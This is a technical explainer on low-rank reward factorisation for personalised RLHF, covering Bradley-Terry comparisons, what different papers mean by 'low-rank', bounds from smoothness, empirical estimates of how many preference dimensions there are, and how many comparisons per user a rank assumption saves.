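# Low-rank structure in reward and preference models

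## What does it mean to say that preferences are low-rank?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for better responses. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human judgements, then train the language model to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the judgements often disagree, but a single score per response cannot represent their disagreement. Low-rank reward modelling gives each person their own reward function and builds all of these functions from the same few components, so people differ only in how much weight each component gets.

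Low-rank structure reduces the data needed to model each new user's preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) states that a separate model for each user typically needs thousands of judgements from that user, which almost nobody will give. If the components are already known, only a handful of numbers must be estimated for a new user. The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will think of a film they haven't seen from patterns in everyone else's ratings.

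Three questions need separate answers: whether human preferences have this structure, whether the available judgements contain enough information to find the components, and whether a model built this way predicts real people better than one shared model does. Answering any of them requires specifying exactly what has low rank, and the literature uses the phrase for at least four different objects.

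### One reward for everyone

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives each response a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Equivalently, the reward gap is the log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)). Fitting a reward model means searching for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

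*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the usual practice as merging the feedback from all annotators and fitting one reward function to it. This is sensible when people agree but can mislead when they don't. Suppose half of the annotators firmly choose y₁ and the other half firmly choose y₂. The observed share is 50 per cent, so the fitted reward gap is zero, just as it would be if none of the annotators had a preference.

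*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the merged fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function free to take any value. In the paper's example, an assistant helps high-school students apply to college. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less.

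If 80 per cent of customers always choose the other content and 20 per cent always choose the grant information, the fitted reward gap between the two is ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.4. The gap is the same whether the grant is a small convenience to the 20 per cent or determines whether they can afford college.

### The reward matrix

If we keep the annotators' identities, we can give each user u a reward function r_u. The reward matrix then has one row per user and one column per prompt-response pair, and each cell holds that user's reward for that pair. We never observe the whole matrix. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) points out that the number of possible columns is the size of a model's vocabulary (32,000 to 128,000 tokens) raised to the power of its context length (2,048 to 2 million tokens). Each user compares only a few pairs of cells in their row.

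The low-rank assumption says how the rest of the table hangs together:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

The K functions φ_1 to φ_K are the factors, also called base or basis reward functions. Each factor gives a prompt and response a score that is the same for all users. The K numbers in w_u are the user weights. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of factors whose weighted sums reproduce it exactly. Since no one can store a column for every possible text, a neural network computes the factor scores from the prompt and response.

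*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a factor might score. Such labels are a convenience, because fitted factors come without names, many different sets of factors produce the same table, and people often cannot say why they prefer one response to another.

The table shows the arithmetic for a small example with one prompt, four responses and two factors, which we can call detail and warmth. Each column heading gives a response's two factor scores, and each row heading gives a user's two weights.

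| | y₁ (1, 0) | y₂ (0, 1) | y₃ (1, 1) | y₄ (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Ana cares only about detail, Ben cares only about warmth, and Cleo likes detail and dislikes warmth. Cleo's row is Ana's row minus Ben's. Ana's row is not a multiple of Ben's, so one factor cannot reproduce the table, and the rank is two. If we know a fifth response's factor scores, we can calculate Cleo's reward for it without asking her. For a response that scores 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, her reward is 2 − 1 = 1.

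By contrast, pooling the three users' comparisons in equal numbers gives average winning probabilities of 0.61 for y₁, 0.46 for y₂, 0.64 for y₃ and 0.30 for y₄. A single reward model would therefore rank y₃ first, y₁ second and y₄ last, although y₁ is Cleo's favourite and Ben's least favourite, and y₄ is one of Ben's three joint favourites.

Some methods forbid negative weights such as Cleo's −1 on warmth. Bose and colleagues require simplex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so that each user is a blend of the factors. No blend of detail and warmth gives Cleo's row, so a simplex model can represent her only by adding a factor that rewards coldness, which a model with signed weights does not need. The number of factors K then exceeds the rank of the matrix.

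In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared simplex weights with signed weights on 60 artificial users whose tastes they had planted. For 37 per cent of the distinct response pairs, one user preferred what another rejected. With a single factor and simplex weights, held-out accuracy (the share of comparisons kept out of training whose preferred response scores higher) was 0.51, no better than guessing, because a single factor with non-negative weights ranks every pair the same way for every user. A single factor with signed weights reached 0.89. The simplex model also reached 0.89 with two factors, as expected algebraically, because a factor and its reverse can together do what one factor with a signed weight does.

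### Between one reward and a reward each

The formula covers a range of assumptions about how people differ. Rank one means that a single axis accounts for everyone's preferences. If everybody has the same reward function, the rows are identical and the rank is one. But a rank-one matrix can also describe people who have the same preferences with different strength and, if weights can be negative, people who want exactly opposite things.

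Another special case is a population that falls into K groups whose members agree completely. Each group can have its own factor, and each user a one-hot weight vector, with a weight of one on their group's factor and zero on the rest. The rank is therefore at most K. It is lower when one group's reward is a combination of the others'. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo each represented a group, the matrix would still have rank two. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes clustering users in this way when there is too little data to fit individuals.

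With general weights, users don't have to belong to a group. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 belongs to neither of the two groups, and the model doesn't need a third group to represent them. Bose and colleagues prefer general weights because fixed categories, whether demographic or based on personality, can hide the variation within each category.

At the other extreme, every user has an arbitrary reward function, unrelated to anyone else's. The formula r_u = w_u · φ still fits this case, with one factor per user, so it constrains the reward functions only when the number of factors, K, is small.

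Small compared with what? The number of users is one yardstick. The other comes from the way people build reward models. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), a vector of D numbers, and a linear head takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose we give each user an entirely free head v_u, with no assumption about what users share:

r_u(x, y) = v_u · e(x, y).

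The reward matrix is now a table of heads, with D columns, multiplied by a table of embeddings, with D rows, so its rank is at most D whatever the users prefer. Eldagla and colleagues used an embedding with D = 4,096, so a rank of at most 4,096 would follow from the width of their network and would not be evidence about their users. They sampled 200 people from Community Alignment, a large multi-country preference dataset. A table with 200 rows has rank at most 200, so the limit of 4,096 would not have restricted theirs at all.

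The substantive claim is that K is far below both numbers. Eldagla and colleagues tried values of K between 1 and 20 on that dataset, and Park and colleagues assume a shared representation of k numbers, with k much smaller than the embedding's dimension. Some methods replace the linear map from embedding to factors with a small neural network. The architecture then no longer guarantees that the rank is at most D, but the rank is still at most K because there are only K factors.

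A low measured rank can come from consensus as easily as from disagreement that follows a pattern. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two by splitting the weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ gives the shared direction, a single reward function for the population, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. The average weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo are (2/3, 0), so on average the three like detail and are neutral about warmth, and Ben's departure is (−2/3, 1). In a population that agrees about nearly everything, the shared part dominates the matrix and one factor reproduces it almost perfectly, even if the small departures follow no pattern.

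### Four matrices that papers call low-rank

So far the matrix in question has been the table of users' rewards. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put the assumption elsewhere. They start from a description of each user, such as age and education, coded as a vector x (x stands for the person here, not the prompt). The reward is

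r = xᵀΘφ,

where φ is the long vector of features from a pretrained network and Θ is a matrix with one row per user attribute and one column per response feature. Each entry of Θ records how much an attribute changes the value of a feature. In their example, the question is "What is a star?", and the scientifically minded adult wants plasma and gravity while the five-year-old wants a giant glowing ball in the sky.

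If Θ has rank K, it splits into two thin matrices, Θ = UVᵀ. Then Uᵀx serves as the user weights, Vᵀφ serves as the factors, and the reward matrix has rank at most K. With 20 attributes and 4,096 features, a full Θ has 81,920 entries, while a rank-three Θ takes only 3 × (20 + 4,096) = 12,348 numbers. Here too, Lee and colleagues treat predefined groups as a special case, in which the only thing about a person that affects their feedback is their group.

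But a low-rank Θ is a stronger assumption than a low-rank reward matrix, because it forces two users with the same description to have the same rewards. If the description records only age and education, and Ana and Ben are both 34-year-old graduates, the model gives them the same rewards whatever the rank of Θ, even though two factors are enough to represent their actual rewards. A poor result for this kind of model may therefore mean that the recorded attributes are the wrong ones.

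Statisticians who study rankings use the phrase for a table whose rows and columns are both items (players in a tournament, say, or responses), not users. The entry P_ij is the probability that item i beats item j. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016) introduced a family of low-rank conditions on such tables in *When can we rank well from comparisons …?*. In the version from *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (Niranjan and Rajkumar, 2017), a table has rank r under a link function ψ if applying ψ to every entry gives a matrix of rank at most r. For the Bradley-Terry model, the appropriate ψ is the log-odds.

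Ranks are not directly comparable between the two literatures. If m_ij is the log-odds that item i beats item j, then m_ij = −m_ji, because j beats i with the complementary probability. The matrix is therefore skew-symmetric, and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) notes that such a matrix always has even rank. Bradley-Terry sets m_ij = u_i − u_j, where u_i is item i's score, so its matrix has rank two unless all the scores are equal.

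A single scale of merit thus has rank two in this setting, though it would have rank one in the reward matrix. Ana alone generates a rank-two table of comparisons among the four responses. When statisticians loosen the Bradley-Terry form while keeping the rank low, they can also represent cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. These cycles depart from a single scale in a different way than the disagreement between Ana and Ben does.

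LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is even less related to low-rank preferences. It fine-tunes a large network efficiently by keeping the original weight matrices fixed and adding an update made of two thin matrices. Low rank here describes the change in the network's parameters. A developer can use LoRA to train one reward model for the whole population, whose reward matrix has rank one, or can retrain every parameter of a network that outputs eight factors. Bose and colleagues list LoRA as an optional way to train the network behind the factors in their similarly named method, LoRe. Evidence that fine-tuning needs only low-rank updates is not evidence about how people's preferences vary.

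### What comparisons cannot show

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. If Ana's rewards for all four responses rise by 5, from (1, 0, 1, −1) to (6, 5, 6, 4), the differences between them stay the same. The predicted choices therefore stay the same too, and no number of comparisons could detect the change. The same is true of any constant added to a user's rewards for all responses to a prompt. For example, if Ana is delighted with everything the assistant writes about cooking and Ben finds all of it useless, comparisons will not reveal this.

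The rank of the reward matrix is less robust, because two tables that imply the same preference in every possible comparison can have different ranks. With Ana's new row, Cleo's row is no longer a combination of the other two, and the rank rises from two to three.

We can avoid this problem by fixing the constants by convention. *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion* (2026) mentions the usual convention for a single set of Bradley-Terry scores, which is to make them sum to zero. For many users and prompts, this means subtracting from each reward the user's average reward over the responses to that prompt. Ana's row then becomes (0.75, −0.25, 0.75, −1.25) whether or not she has added her 5, Cleo's row is again Ana's minus Ben's, and the rank is two.

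Shenfeld and colleagues reach the same result by giving their matrix one column per pair of responses and filling it with reward differences. When a paper estimates a rank from comparisons, the data provide evidence only about the rank of such a matrix of differences. A factor that scored only the topic of a prompt would add the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt, so it would cancel out of the differences.

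Under Bradley-Terry, the scale of a user's weights affects how consistently they choose. For example, doubling all of a user's rewards turns a 73 per cent preference into an 88 per cent one. This does not change which response the user's reward function ranks higher, so it does not affect held-out accuracy.

### Log-odds, not probabilities

The factorisation applies to rewards and to their differences, which are log-odds under Bradley-Terry, but not to the probabilities themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues write their model as P = σ(ΛᵀΦ), where P is the table of choice probabilities, Λ holds the user weights and Φ holds the factor differences for each pair of responses. The product ΛᵀΦ has rank at most K, but P generally has a higher rank because σ is nonlinear and is applied to each entry separately.

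Two users and two comparisons are enough to see it. There is one factor. It favours the first response by 1 in one pair and by 2 in the other, and the users' weights are 0 and 1. The log-odds are

(0, 0) for one user and (1, 2) for the other.

One row is zero times the other, so the rank is one. The probabilities are

(0.5, 0.5) and (0.73, 0.88).

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two. The indifferent user's row was all zeros, which added nothing to the rank, but it is now all halves, which adds one.

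In larger tables the effect can be much bigger than one extra component. In *Matrix Completion Under Monotonic Single Index Models*, Ganti, Balzano and Willett (2015) multiplied every entry of a 30 × 20 matrix of rank five by a constant c, then applied the logistic function. A larger c makes the logistic curve steeper. The number of components needed to reproduce the result to within 1 per cent rose rapidly with c. A large c corresponds to people who choose firmly, so preferences built from five factors can need far more components when people are decided than when they waver.

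The same holds for item-by-item comparisons. Veerathu and Rajkumar observe in *On The Structure of Parametric Tournaments* that tables of preference probabilities always have high rank, even under the Bradley-Terry model, where the table of log-odds has rank two.

So whether preferences are low-rank depends on the link function. The older Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, and it can give the same preferences a different rank. For example, a log-odds table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one. Converting it to probabilities and then to Thurstone's scale gives rows of roughly (0.62, 1.18) and (1.18, 2.10), which are not proportional, so the rank is two.

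The discrepancy here is too small to matter to most analysts. A more tempting mistake is to take the raw record of who chose what, coded as zeros and ones, and count its large singular values, which are the sizes of a matrix's independent components. That record is a noisy sample of the probabilities, so the count reflects the bending and the noise as well as the factors. Shenfeld and colleagues decompose the raw record this way, but only to get starting values, which they refine under the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

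## Why expect a few factors to be enough?

Some arguments that a few factors can describe a whole population's preferences concern people's tastes, some concern smooth functions in general, and others rest on measurements of texts and embeddings. Splitting the reward matrix in two helps show what each argument supports.

Suppose that everything people care about in a response comes down to 20 attributes, such as detail, warmth and humour, and that each user has a weight for each attribute. The reward matrix is then a product,

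R = AB,

where A has a row of 20 weights for each user and B has a column of 20 attribute scores for each response. The rank of a product is at most the smaller of the ranks of its two parts. R can therefore have rank three because the users' weights follow three patterns, or because the responses differ in only three ways.

In the extreme case where the responses differ only in length, every user's reward differences are multiples of the same list of length differences, so their rank is one however varied the users are. If the developer later adds jokes to some of the responses, a second factor can appear that earlier measurements could not have shown.

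### Tastes that go together

The usual argument is that people's tastes are correlated. For example, someone who wants sources may also want caveats and precise numbers. If so, much of the information in the 20 columns of A is redundant.

Research on other kinds of taste provides precedents. Rentfrow and colleagues published a five-factor model of musical preferences in 2011. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) cites Koren, Bell and Volinsky's 2009 account of matrix factorisation in recommender systems. This method gives each viewer and each film a short vector and predicts the viewer's rating from the product of the two. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) points to the Big Five personality traits and to eigenfaces, a small set of standard faces whose mixtures reproduce most of the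 variation between real faces. Eigenfaces are a precedent for B because they describe the things people look at rather than the people judging them.

A few factors cover nearly all the variation between users only when the correlations between attribute weights are strong and clustered. If the weights on the 20 attributes each have variance 1 across users, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the largest component accounts for 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 of the total variance of 20, or 33.5 per cent. Each of the other 19 components covers 3.5 per cent, so reaching 90 per cent takes 18 components.

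If the attributes fall into four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between groups, each group gives one large component of size 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6. Together these four components cover 92 per cent of the variance. If the correlation within groups is only 0.5, they cover 60 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent takes 16 components.

How people's weights on the attributes of text are correlated is an empirical question, but some papers start from an assumption about it. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a user's preferences as lying on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are preference descriptors. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) assumes that a small set of factors drives most choices in many everyday domains.

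Judgements of text differ from song and film ratings in ways that weaken the analogy. A film service has a fixed catalogue, and thousands of people rate the same film, so an analyst can see directly that people who like one film tend to like another. Chatbot users mostly judge responses to their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of responses.

Most people also share some standards for text. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' analysis of chatbot comparisons, accuracy was a likely reason for 29 per cent of the choices and clarity for 48 per cent. Few people want inaccurate or unclear answers, but we can't tell from this agreement how many factors are needed to describe where people disagree.

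Tastes can also vary with the situation. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that in computer science, conciseness often meant compact code, and a wish for humour, which matters in the arts, was almost absent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, give the example of a user who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. A factor can take the prompt into account, so this doesn't rule out a low-rank model. But if the people who want brevity in one setting differ from those who want it in another, brevity needs a separate weight for each setting, and the number of factors grows.

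### What smoothness guarantees

Udell and Townsend offer an argument that makes no claim about psychology. They suppose that each row i of a table has a hidden description α_i, each column j has a hidden description β_j, and a fixed function f produces every entry, X_ij = f(α_i, β_j). For rewards, α_i would describe a user and β_j would describe a prompt and its response. They call the model "nice" if the descriptions are bounded and f is smooth, in the sense that its derivatives grow at most exponentially with their order.

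Smoothness helps because a smooth function is close to a polynomial. Suppose that users differ in a single trait a, such as their appetite for technical detail, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose also that no derivative of the reward with respect to a exceeds 1 in size. The first four terms of the Taylor series are

r(a, y) ≈ c₀(y) + c₁(y) a + c₂(y) a² + c₃(y) a³.

The four functions c₀ to c₃ are the same for everyone, so they serve as factors. The user's weights are (1, a, a², a³). The omitted terms add up to at most 1/4! + 1/5! + …, which is about 0.05. Four factors therefore reproduce every reward to within about 0.05, however many users there are, even though the reward is not linear in the trait.

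This works well only when people differ in very few traits. A cubic polynomial has 10 terms for two traits, 56 for five and 286 for ten, and the error bound also gets worse with more traits.

Udell and Townsend set out to remove the dependence on the number of traits. They measure a table by its ε-rank, the smallest rank of any table that matches it to within ε in every cell. The proof starts with the Taylor series, which turns each row and each column into a very long vector, so that every entry is close to the product of two such vectors. It then applies the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a linear map can compress a set of long vectors into far fewer dimensions and nearly preserve the products between them. For a table with n rows and n columns, they obtain a rank of at most

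8 log(2n + 1) × (1 + 2(C_u + C_v + 1)/ε)²,

rounded up, with an error in each cell of at most ε times the largest value that f can take. C_u and C_v are constants that depend on the model and not on n.

Apart from the constants, the bound grows like log(n)/ε². For 10,000 users, 10,000 responses and ε = 0.1, this is 9.21/0.01, or about 920. The full expression gives almost 35,000, even if we set C_u and C_v to zero. A table of this size cannot have a rank above 10,000, so the bound places no restriction on the rank at this scale.

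An ε of 0.1 is not a demanding standard either. If rewards run from −5 to 5, it allows an error of 0.5 in each reward, and therefore an error of 1 in the difference between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error of 1 can turn indifference into a 73 per cent preference. For 10,000 users, log(n)/ε² falls to six factors only when ε reaches 1.24, which allows errors larger than the largest reward in the table.

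Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, accepts the proof but corrects the original paper's claim that the bound does not depend on the number of hidden traits, m. He traced the constants C_u and C_v through the proof and found that both exceed m^m. With ten traits, each constant is more than 10 billion, and the bound for the 10,000 × 10,000 table is about 10²⁵. He derived a better bound, but it still grows exponentially with m. He also pointed out that when m is fixed, the Taylor series alone limits the rank for tables of any size, so a bound that grows with the logarithm of n is no improvement once the table is large enough.

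For some functions, the bound on the rank does not depend on the number of traits. Budzinskiy proves this when f depends only on the inner product of the two descriptions or only on the distance between them, and for a family of similarity functions called shift-invariant positive-definite kernels. His result explains a simulation by Udell and Townsend, who drew random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and computed a smooth function of the distance between them. For tables of up to 3,000 rows and moderate accuracy, the rank they needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the table's size.

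Rewards of the form w_u · φ are inner products, so they belong to a favourable class too, but the guarantee is still weak. With ε = 0.1, Budzinskiy's bound for inner products is smaller than the table itself only when the table has more than about 19,000 rows and columns. For a table with a billion of each, the bound is 38,291, well above the limit that an embedding of 4,096 numbers already sets.

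Udell and Townsend warned, based on their theorem, that large tables can be approximately low-rank without any explanation like the one often given for film ratings, that a few genres account for everyone's taste. After the correction, this is still true in the favourable classes if "low" means thousands of components in a table with millions of rows, but not if it means six. Smoothness produces a rank that small only if people or responses vary in one or two ways to begin with, so a reliable measurement of six would need an explanation in the users, the responses or the method of measurement.

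### Twenty-one reasons for a choice

Vodrahalli and colleagues have come closest to counting human preferences. They began with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. After removing ties, non-English conversations and those with more than one turn, they had 18,319 left. For each one, they asked GPT-4o to list preferences that could explain the person's choice.

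This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1 per cent of the conversations. These contain more than 89 per cent of the 4,469 preferences. Besides clarity and accuracy, the most common were thoroughness (39 per cent of conversations), conciseness and relevance (15 per cent each) and engagement (11 per cent).

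To check the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave 50 people 20 tasks each. Each task showed a question, two responses and the one another person had preferred, and asked why that person might have preferred it. Participants could tick any of five reasons or "other reason(s)". They ticked the reason that GPT-4o had written for that pair more than 70 per cent of the time and "other" 8.35 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the 21 categories cover more than 90 per cent of real human preferences.

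But the rank of the reward matrix depends on how the weights on these 21 categories vary from user to user, which the study did not measure. If all users had the same 21 weights, the matrix would have rank one. If the weights varied independently and the responses differed in all 21 ways, the rank would be 21. The rank could also exceed 21, because a category such as conciseness covers different wishes in different topics.

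The number 21 also depends on the 1 per cent threshold, without which there would be 230 categories. The human check is also limited because participants explained strangers' choices, and one of the five reasons was always written for the pair in front of them. A low rate of "other" shows that people find these explanations plausible, but not that the explanations moved the original judges or that the judges differed from one another in only a few ways. The low dimension here is a property of the reasons a language model gives for preferring the available responses.

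### Components of embedded text

Zhang and colleagues' reward model, P-GenRM, scores responses for individual users. It uses a user's past choices and any stated wishes to write a description of what that user wants in the current situation, derives scoring criteria from the description and then scores the responses. To find groups of similar users, the researchers turned each description into an embedding, stacked the embeddings into a matrix and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them by the amount of variation.

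They did this for users from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For both, they plotted how much of the matrix's singular values a given number of components retains, and chose 50 components because more added little.

The matrix's rows are embeddings of descriptions that a language model wrote, not rewards, and one user can have several rows, one for each situation. If the model tends to describe everyone in the same stock phrases, the curve will flatten early even if the people are very different. The low dimension is therefore a property of the embedded descriptions, and only indirectly of the users.

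Zhang and colleagues also used 50 as the number of groups, which is different from the number of dimensions, since people who differ along a single dimension can still be divided into 50 groups. When the researchers varied the number of groups, accuracy rose up to 50, levelled off and was slightly lower at 100. This supports using 50 groups in their method, but it isn't evidence about the rank of people's rewards.

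In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to differences between response embeddings. For each of 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by a GPT model, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred response. They then used each principal component of these differences as a separate reward function.

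An embedding of D numbers has D components, and each component gives one reward function. A model with embeddings of 2,048 numbers therefore gave 2,048 reward functions, and one with embeddings of 4,096 gave 4,096. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100, and most of those that did well on some type of comparison were among the first 40.

The calculation they use to motivate the method does not establish the approximate connection they describe between principal components and the Bradley-Terry fit. It shifts the differences so that they average zero, and for small t it replaces 1 − σ(t) with 1/2 + ct. This leads to the equation Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, w is the reward direction and λ > 0 is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The equation has the same form as the one that defines a principal component, but the slope c is −1/4, so a non-zero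 w would need a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have. The only solution is w = 0. Shifting the average to zero removed the information that distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones.

The case for these components is therefore empirical. With the smaller model, one component picked the more humorous response in 96 per cent of test comparisons, against 69 per cent for a single reward function trained in the usual way. With the larger model, the figures were 95 and 89 per cent. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components using the same test comparisons used to score them, and each fine-grained category had only a little over 80 comparisons. If all 100 components picked at random, the best would score about 64 per cent on 80 comparisons. Luck cannot account for 96 per cent, but choosing components this way inflates all their scores.

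The 550,000 comparisons have no record of who made them. If one person had supplied all the labels, PCA would still return thousands of components, because it measures how responses differ. PCA orders the components by how much the responses vary in each direction, and people may not care about the directions with the most variation.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The universities differ in many ways, including their place in the alphabet, but the student probably cares about small classes and a liberal-arts focus. To identify the differences that matter, the researchers asked a language model for reasons to choose each option, condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and found a direction for each in an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

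Ten dimensions for moral dilemmas, ten for films and fifteen for wines captured 14 to 17 per cent of the variance between options. Fifteen dimensions captured only 6 per cent for language model responses. This was 14 per cent of what the best possible fifteen directions would capture, so even those would capture only about 40 per cent of the variance.

The responses therefore vary in many more than fifteen ways in this embedding. This is not evidence that people's preferences vary in as many ways, because people may ignore most of the variation. In experiments with 450 participants judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that fits guided by the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than random projections did. This is more direct support than any count of components for the idea that a few directions matter to people, though the experiments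 did not cover judgements of chatbot responses.

### More names than directions

Counting components requires a rule for which ones are large enough to count. Effective rank avoids a cut-off. We divide each singular value s_i by the sum of all of them to get a share p_i, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single non-zero value gives 1. Two vectors of equal length that point in almost the same direction (cosine 0.98) have an effective rank of about 1.36.

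Eldagla and colleagues applied this measure to eleven concepts, including helpfulness, safety, confidence and formatting. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed only in that concept. The concept's direction in a reward model was the average difference between the paired responses' embeddings. The eleven directions had an effective rank of only 3.48. Five that the researchers describe as quality concepts had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

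This low dimension is a property of the embedding. If two concepts have almost the same direction, a linear reward function can hardly reward one without the other. If one user cares about safety and another about values in general, the model would give them almost identical reward functions, and an analyst could mistake this limitation of the embedding for agreement between the users.

The figure also depends on which model writes the examples and which concepts are chosen. When Eldagla and colleagues gave the same prompts to a second language model, the directions for six concepts had an average cosine of 0.67 with the original ones, and the direction for repetition was partly reversed. A revised set of twelve concepts, with fewer quality concepts and six new stylistic ones, had an effective rank of 5.19.

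Effective rank is not comparable with a share of variance. In a matrix with one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1, the first component accounts for 100/120, or 83 per cent, of the variance, because variance depends on the squares of the singular values. Most analysts would call this matrix nearly rank-one. Its effective rank is 13.9, because effective rank uses the unsquared values, and the twenty small ones make up two-thirds of their total.

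Another way to count factors is to raise K until held-out accuracy stops improving. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this happens at six. This method can understate the number of factors. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation, the users' planted tastes combined ten of the twelve concepts, but accuracy levelled off at four factors. A model can leave out several real dimensions of taste and still order most pairs of responses correctly.

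To determine how many factors are needed to describe people's preferences, we would need a matrix with a row for each real person, a column for each response, and that person's reward for the response in each entry. None of the spectra above comes from such a matrix. Eldagla and colleagues fit separate reward directions to real users, but these directions stayed close to the shared one and did not reliably improve accuracy, so they contain little disagreement from which to estimate a rank.

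## How many comparisons does a rank assumption save?

A reward matrix for d₁ users and d₂ items has d₁ × d₂ entries, all of them unknown if we assume nothing about the users. If the matrix has rank K, we can write it as a d₁ × K table of user weights multiplied by a K × d₂ table of factor scores, which leaves K(d₁ + d₂) unknown numbers. For 10,000 users, 1,000 items and five factors, the count falls from 10 million to 55,000.

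Thekumparampil and Xu (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data*, give the exact count as K(d₁ + d₂) − K². We subtract K² because we can replace the factors with mixtures of themselves and adjust the user weights to compensate without changing any reward. In this example the correction is only 25.

A comparison has two outcomes, so it gives at most one bit. We should therefore expect the number of comparisons needed to grow at least in proportion to the number of unknowns. It is less obvious that proportional growth is enough, because each comparison is a noisy observation of the difference between two entries, and most entries never appear in a comparison.

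### When everyone judges the same items

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proved in *Preference Completion* that it is enough, up to logarithmic factors. In their setting, users compare random pairs of items from a fixed list, such as films, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Because searching all tables of rank K for the best fit is computationally intractable, Park and colleagues limit the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values. A low limit favours low-rank tables.

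Their theorem bounds the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted table predicts choices than the best table within the limit does. The average covers all possible comparisons, including those that nobody made:

excess loss ≤ Cκ √(λ(d₁ + d₂)/n) × log(d₁ + d₂).

Here n is the expected number of comparisons, C is a universal constant, and κ measures how unevenly the comparisons are spread over users and items. The number λ sets the limit on the nuclear norm and is roughly K times the square of the largest reward. If we take the largest reward to be 1, the bound becomes small once each user makes more than about

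K(1 + d₂/d₁) log²(d₁ + d₂)

comparisons. Park and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any method, there is a reward matrix within the limit on which, at least half the time, the excess loss is at least a constant times √(λ(d₁ + d₂)/n), or times 1 if that is smaller. So about K(1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons per user are necessary, and no cleverer algorithm can remove more than the logarithms.

With 1,000 items and five factors, the requirement before logarithms depends on the number of users as follows.

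| Users | Unknown numbers | Comparisons per user, before logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,050 | 505 |
| 100 | 5,500 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 55,000 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 505,000 | 5.05 |

Every user's comparisons help estimate the same 5,000 factor scores. Each additional user adds only five unknown weights, so the number of unknowns per user falls towards five as the population grows. With 10,000 users it is 5.5, whereas a user modelled alone has 1,000 unknown rewards, about 180 times as many.

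With 10,000 users, log²(d₁ + d₂) is about 87, which raises the number of comparisons per user from 5.5 to 476. For a user modelled alone, Park and colleagues give K d₂ log d₂, or about 34,500. The factor K looks unnecessary, because a single row has rank one whatever the rank of the whole table. Without it, the figure is about 6,900, and modelling users together still reduces the number of comparisons 14-fold.

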